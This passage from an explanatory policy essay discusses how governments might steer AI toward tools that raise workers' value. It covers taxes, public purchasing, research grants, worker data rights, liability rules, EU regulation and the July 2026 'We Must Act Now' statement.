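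Path dependence can also help a government, because each clean invention makes the next one more likely. In the car study's simulations, clean know-how caught up with dirty know-how well after 2030 if fuel prices stayed at their 2005 level. A permanent 40 percent increase in fuel prices in 2006 brought that forward to 2020. The same increase had much less effect when the researchers removed the influence of past inventions from the simulations. They concluded that governments should act strongly at first and could relax later.

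How far this applies to AI is uncertain. Developers of automation and of assistants can start from the same general model, so they have much of their know-how in common, but they still need different data, training tasks, tests and customers. Waiting also lets a government learn more about which tools raise pay. That is a good reason to begin with policies that are easy to reverse, such as prizes and small purchases, and to avoid ones that commit a country to a particular product.

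### Taxes, public purchasing and research grants

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest nine directions for American policy. They want the government to use its influence in health care and education, hire AI experts, direct research grants, run competitions, equalise taxes on labour and machines, enforce competition law, give workers a voice, protect workers' expertise and loosen occupational licensing. They do not draft laws for these proposals or estimate what they would cost.

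Equal taxation is the simplest option because officials don't have to decide which machines are good. A company would face the same tax rate whether it spent its next dollar on hiring, training, equipment or software. This differs from the corrective tax in the layoff-trap model, which would deliberately make automation more expensive. South Korea took a small step toward equal taxation in 2017, when it reduced a tax break for automation equipment by up to two percentage points. The United States moved away from it in 2025 by restoring the immediate deduction for equipment.

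Public purchasing could have a bigger effect, because in some industries the government is the main customer. Americans spent $4.9 trillion on health care in 2023, and public insurance paid $2.1 trillion of it. Public money also covers 92 percent of spending on schools. Officials could specify that AI for classrooms must help teachers, or pay for more kinds of care by nurse practitioners who use AI. To win this business, a company would have to design a product that made nurses more capable.

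The United States has used policy to spread technology before. In 2009 Congress approved payments for hospitals that adopted electronic health records and penalties for those that did not. In less than a decade, the share of hospitals with electronic records rose from about 10 percent to nearly 100 percent. A separate subsidy helped schools get internet connections, and 95 percent of public-school classrooms had WiFi by 2021. Both programmes spread a technology quickly, but neither shows that officials can make it good to work with, and many doctors complain that electronic records made them into typists.

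Research grants could pay for work that companies neglect, such as how to design AI that improves people's judgement. The federal government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, which Acemoglu and colleagues think is enough to make a difference. That annual sum is only about twice what Meta reportedly offered a single researcher, so grants probably can't compete with companies for the people who build the largest models. They might achieve more by paying for expensive trials of people and AI working together, which few developers want to fund.

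Two of the nine proposals deal with obstacles to selling such tools. Stricter merger rules could push start-ups to build for customers other than the dominant companies. Looser licensing would let nurses and paralegals use AI to do work now reserved for doctors and lawyers. The American Medical Association has resisted this kind of change for decades. Licensing reform is good for patients and nurses, but describing it as pro-worker ignores doctors, whose pay might well fall.

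### Workers' rights, liability and limits on autonomy

Companies increasingly train AI on recordings of their employees at work. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that few people would willingly train an apprentice designed to replace them. If employees owned a record of their expertise, a company would have to buy permission to use it. This would make automation more expensive and give workers a payment, or perhaps a share in the machine, while their expertise was still valuable.

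An individual right does little for workers unless they can bargain together, because a developer may need only a few experts. Suppose 10,000 bookkeepers have nearly the same skills and a developer needs recordings of 50. Each bookkeeper has reason to accept a low price before someone else does, and afterwards the machine competes with all 10,000. This is one reason to combine the right with the economists' proposal for a stronger worker voice. California adopted a narrow version in 2024. Its courts won't enforce a contract clause that lets a digital replica do a performer's work if the clause is vague about the uses and the performer had no lawyer or union. Actors have distinctive faces and voices, so they are in a much stronger bargaining position than bookkeepers.

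Liability changes which machine is cheapest. If an agent makes one mistake in every 1,000 jobs, and each mistake costs a stranger $20,000, the average harm is $20 per job. A company that never has to pay for that harm will ignore it. If the company is liable, a $10 human review that catches three-quarters of the mistakes is worth buying, because it saves an average of $15 per job. But liability also rewards developers for making the agent more reliable, and the review might then no longer be worth $10. Liability therefore keeps reviewers employed only while they prevent enough harm to justify their cost.

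The European Union adopted new liability rules in 2024 that cover defective software, including AI. They apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. Injured people won't have to prove the manufacturer was careless, though they must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm. The rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses or discrimination, so a tenant wrongly rejected by an AI system would have to rely on other laws.

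The most direct way to favour tools over agents is to limit what machines may do without a person. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that people be able to oversee, overrule and stop AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, although the European Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone these requirements. The law restricts how organisations use agents but doesn't stop anyone from building them.

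O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues would go much further in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). They argue that an economy devoted to endless growth will produce AI that pursues it too, and they want caps on resource use, common ownership of AI and priority for tools over agents. A cap would slow everything that uses a lot of computing. But if companies could still bid for the computing that remained, some would use it to replace their most expensive staff, so a cap would favour tools only if it came with rules about how the computing could be used.

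By December 2026, governments had adopted parts of several of these policies, mostly for other reasons. None of the American or European measures described here was designed to make AI raise the value of ordinary workers' skills.

### "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson were among those who signed "We Must Act Now", a statement that Lichtenberg (2026) reprints in *‘We are driving in the fog’*. The signatories warn about radically more powerful AI. They say AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and much faster, with both large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards. Economists, policymakers and technology leaders must therefore, they argue, build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions needed to steer AI" so that it complements people and benefits society.

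The four organisers were Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR. Korinek had joined Anthropic's economics team in March, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact* (2026). More than 200 people signed, including 16 Nobel laureates. The signatories also included OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Silicon Canals adds OpenAI's Noam Brown and Boaz Barak, and reports that all of them signed as individuals. Their signatures don't oblige any company to publish data on jobs, pay for retraining or delay a product.

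The statement is 88 words long, and The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see* criticizes it for containing no policy, number or proposed law. It also doesn't specify which machines complement people. Brynjolfsson has warned against machines that imitate us, whereas Agrawal has argued that a machine built to replace one person's skill can help many others, so they could both sign the statement and still fund opposite products. The statement doesn't explain who should decide, either. Yoshua Bengio, who signed it, said in a separate comment quoted by ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) that society should make "collective, democratic choices, rather than letting market forces play out".

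"We Must Act Now" doesn't call for a pause in AI development. About two weeks after it appeared, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. This is evidence that not all developers want to race. It fits the view that each would slow down if the others did, though signing a statement is much easier than slowing down.

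### Could governments choose well?

AEI argues that officials can't know enough to pick the right machines. People expected cash machines to eliminate bank tellers, but the machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and gave tellers other work. An official trying to protect tellers might have blocked this change. AEI would rather governments pay for education and training, keep markets competitive and strengthen safety nets.

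This is a strong objection to choosing products and a much weaker one to changing general rules. Nobody needs to predict the future of banking to tax a teller and a cash machine at the same rate, or to make a company pay for the harm it causes. A public hospital has to choose anyway, since buying no AI system is also a choice. It may as well test whether nurses do better with a system, and stop buying it if they don't. The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026) describes the launch of the nine proposals, where Autor spoke of "steering it modestly", which is sensible for people who admit they can predict little.

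Established companies may also capture the money. If a government subsidised "AI that helps workers", vendors would relabel their automation products as assistants, and the largest vendors would have the most lobbyists to press their case. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest prizes as a partial solution, because the government pays for a result and any company can try to achieve it. They observe that China subsidises many competing firms and lets most of them fail, but they doubt that American politics would tolerate so many publicly funded failures. A prize also needs a test that a start-up can pass and lobbyists can't easily redefine, such as whether nurses using a system miss fewer infections. "Pro-worker" is too open to dispute to serve as that test.

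Acemoglu told the same audience that steering AI wouldn't work if people left it all to government, and that AI researchers' own priorities had to change. He is probably right, but companies can replace researchers who object, so objecting works best if many researchers do it or if the law supports them.

### What one country can do alone

The usual objection to all these proposals, that another country will ignore them, is more serious for some goals than for others. Health care and education make up about 24 percent of the American economy, and most of that work happens near the patient or pupil. A hospital in Ohio that keeps more nurses won't lose its patients to one in Shenzhen. If the country chose badly, it would have higher taxes or worse care, but foreign competition wouldn't force it to change.

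Software, finance and chip design are different, because customers can buy from abroad. If one country made its software companies keep people in charge and this raised their costs, foreign companies would take some of their business. The country could apply the same rules to everything sold within its borders, but its exporters would still be at a disadvantage elsewhere.

A country with a large market can also influence what foreign firms invent. In the car study, if fuel prices rose 10 percent in Germany alone, a firm with a third of its patents there would produce about 3 percent more clean patents, wherever its laboratories were. The same price rise in a country that made up only 3 percent of the firm's market would have about a tenth of that effect. The United States or the European Union could therefore have a substantial effect by acting alone, while Denmark would have very little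 unless it joined them.

Rival governments may also want AI that keeps people useful. Platformer reported that in July 2026 China declined, for the first time, to set a numerical target for the urban jobs it would create over the next five years. Its planners may only have wanted more flexibility, but a government that worries about mass unemployment has its own reasons to want such AI, whatever the United States does.

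One country alone would find it much harder to stop superintelligence. An American ban would slow the companies that lead the field, and the delay might be valuable, but foreign developers would continue and some American researchers might join them. As more countries obeyed a ban, each would also be more tempted to break it, because it would face fewer rivals. Subsidies for a better alternative instead give other countries a reason to adopt it. Once German subsidies and Chinese factories had made solar panels cheap, other countries bought them to save money, without any need for enforcement.
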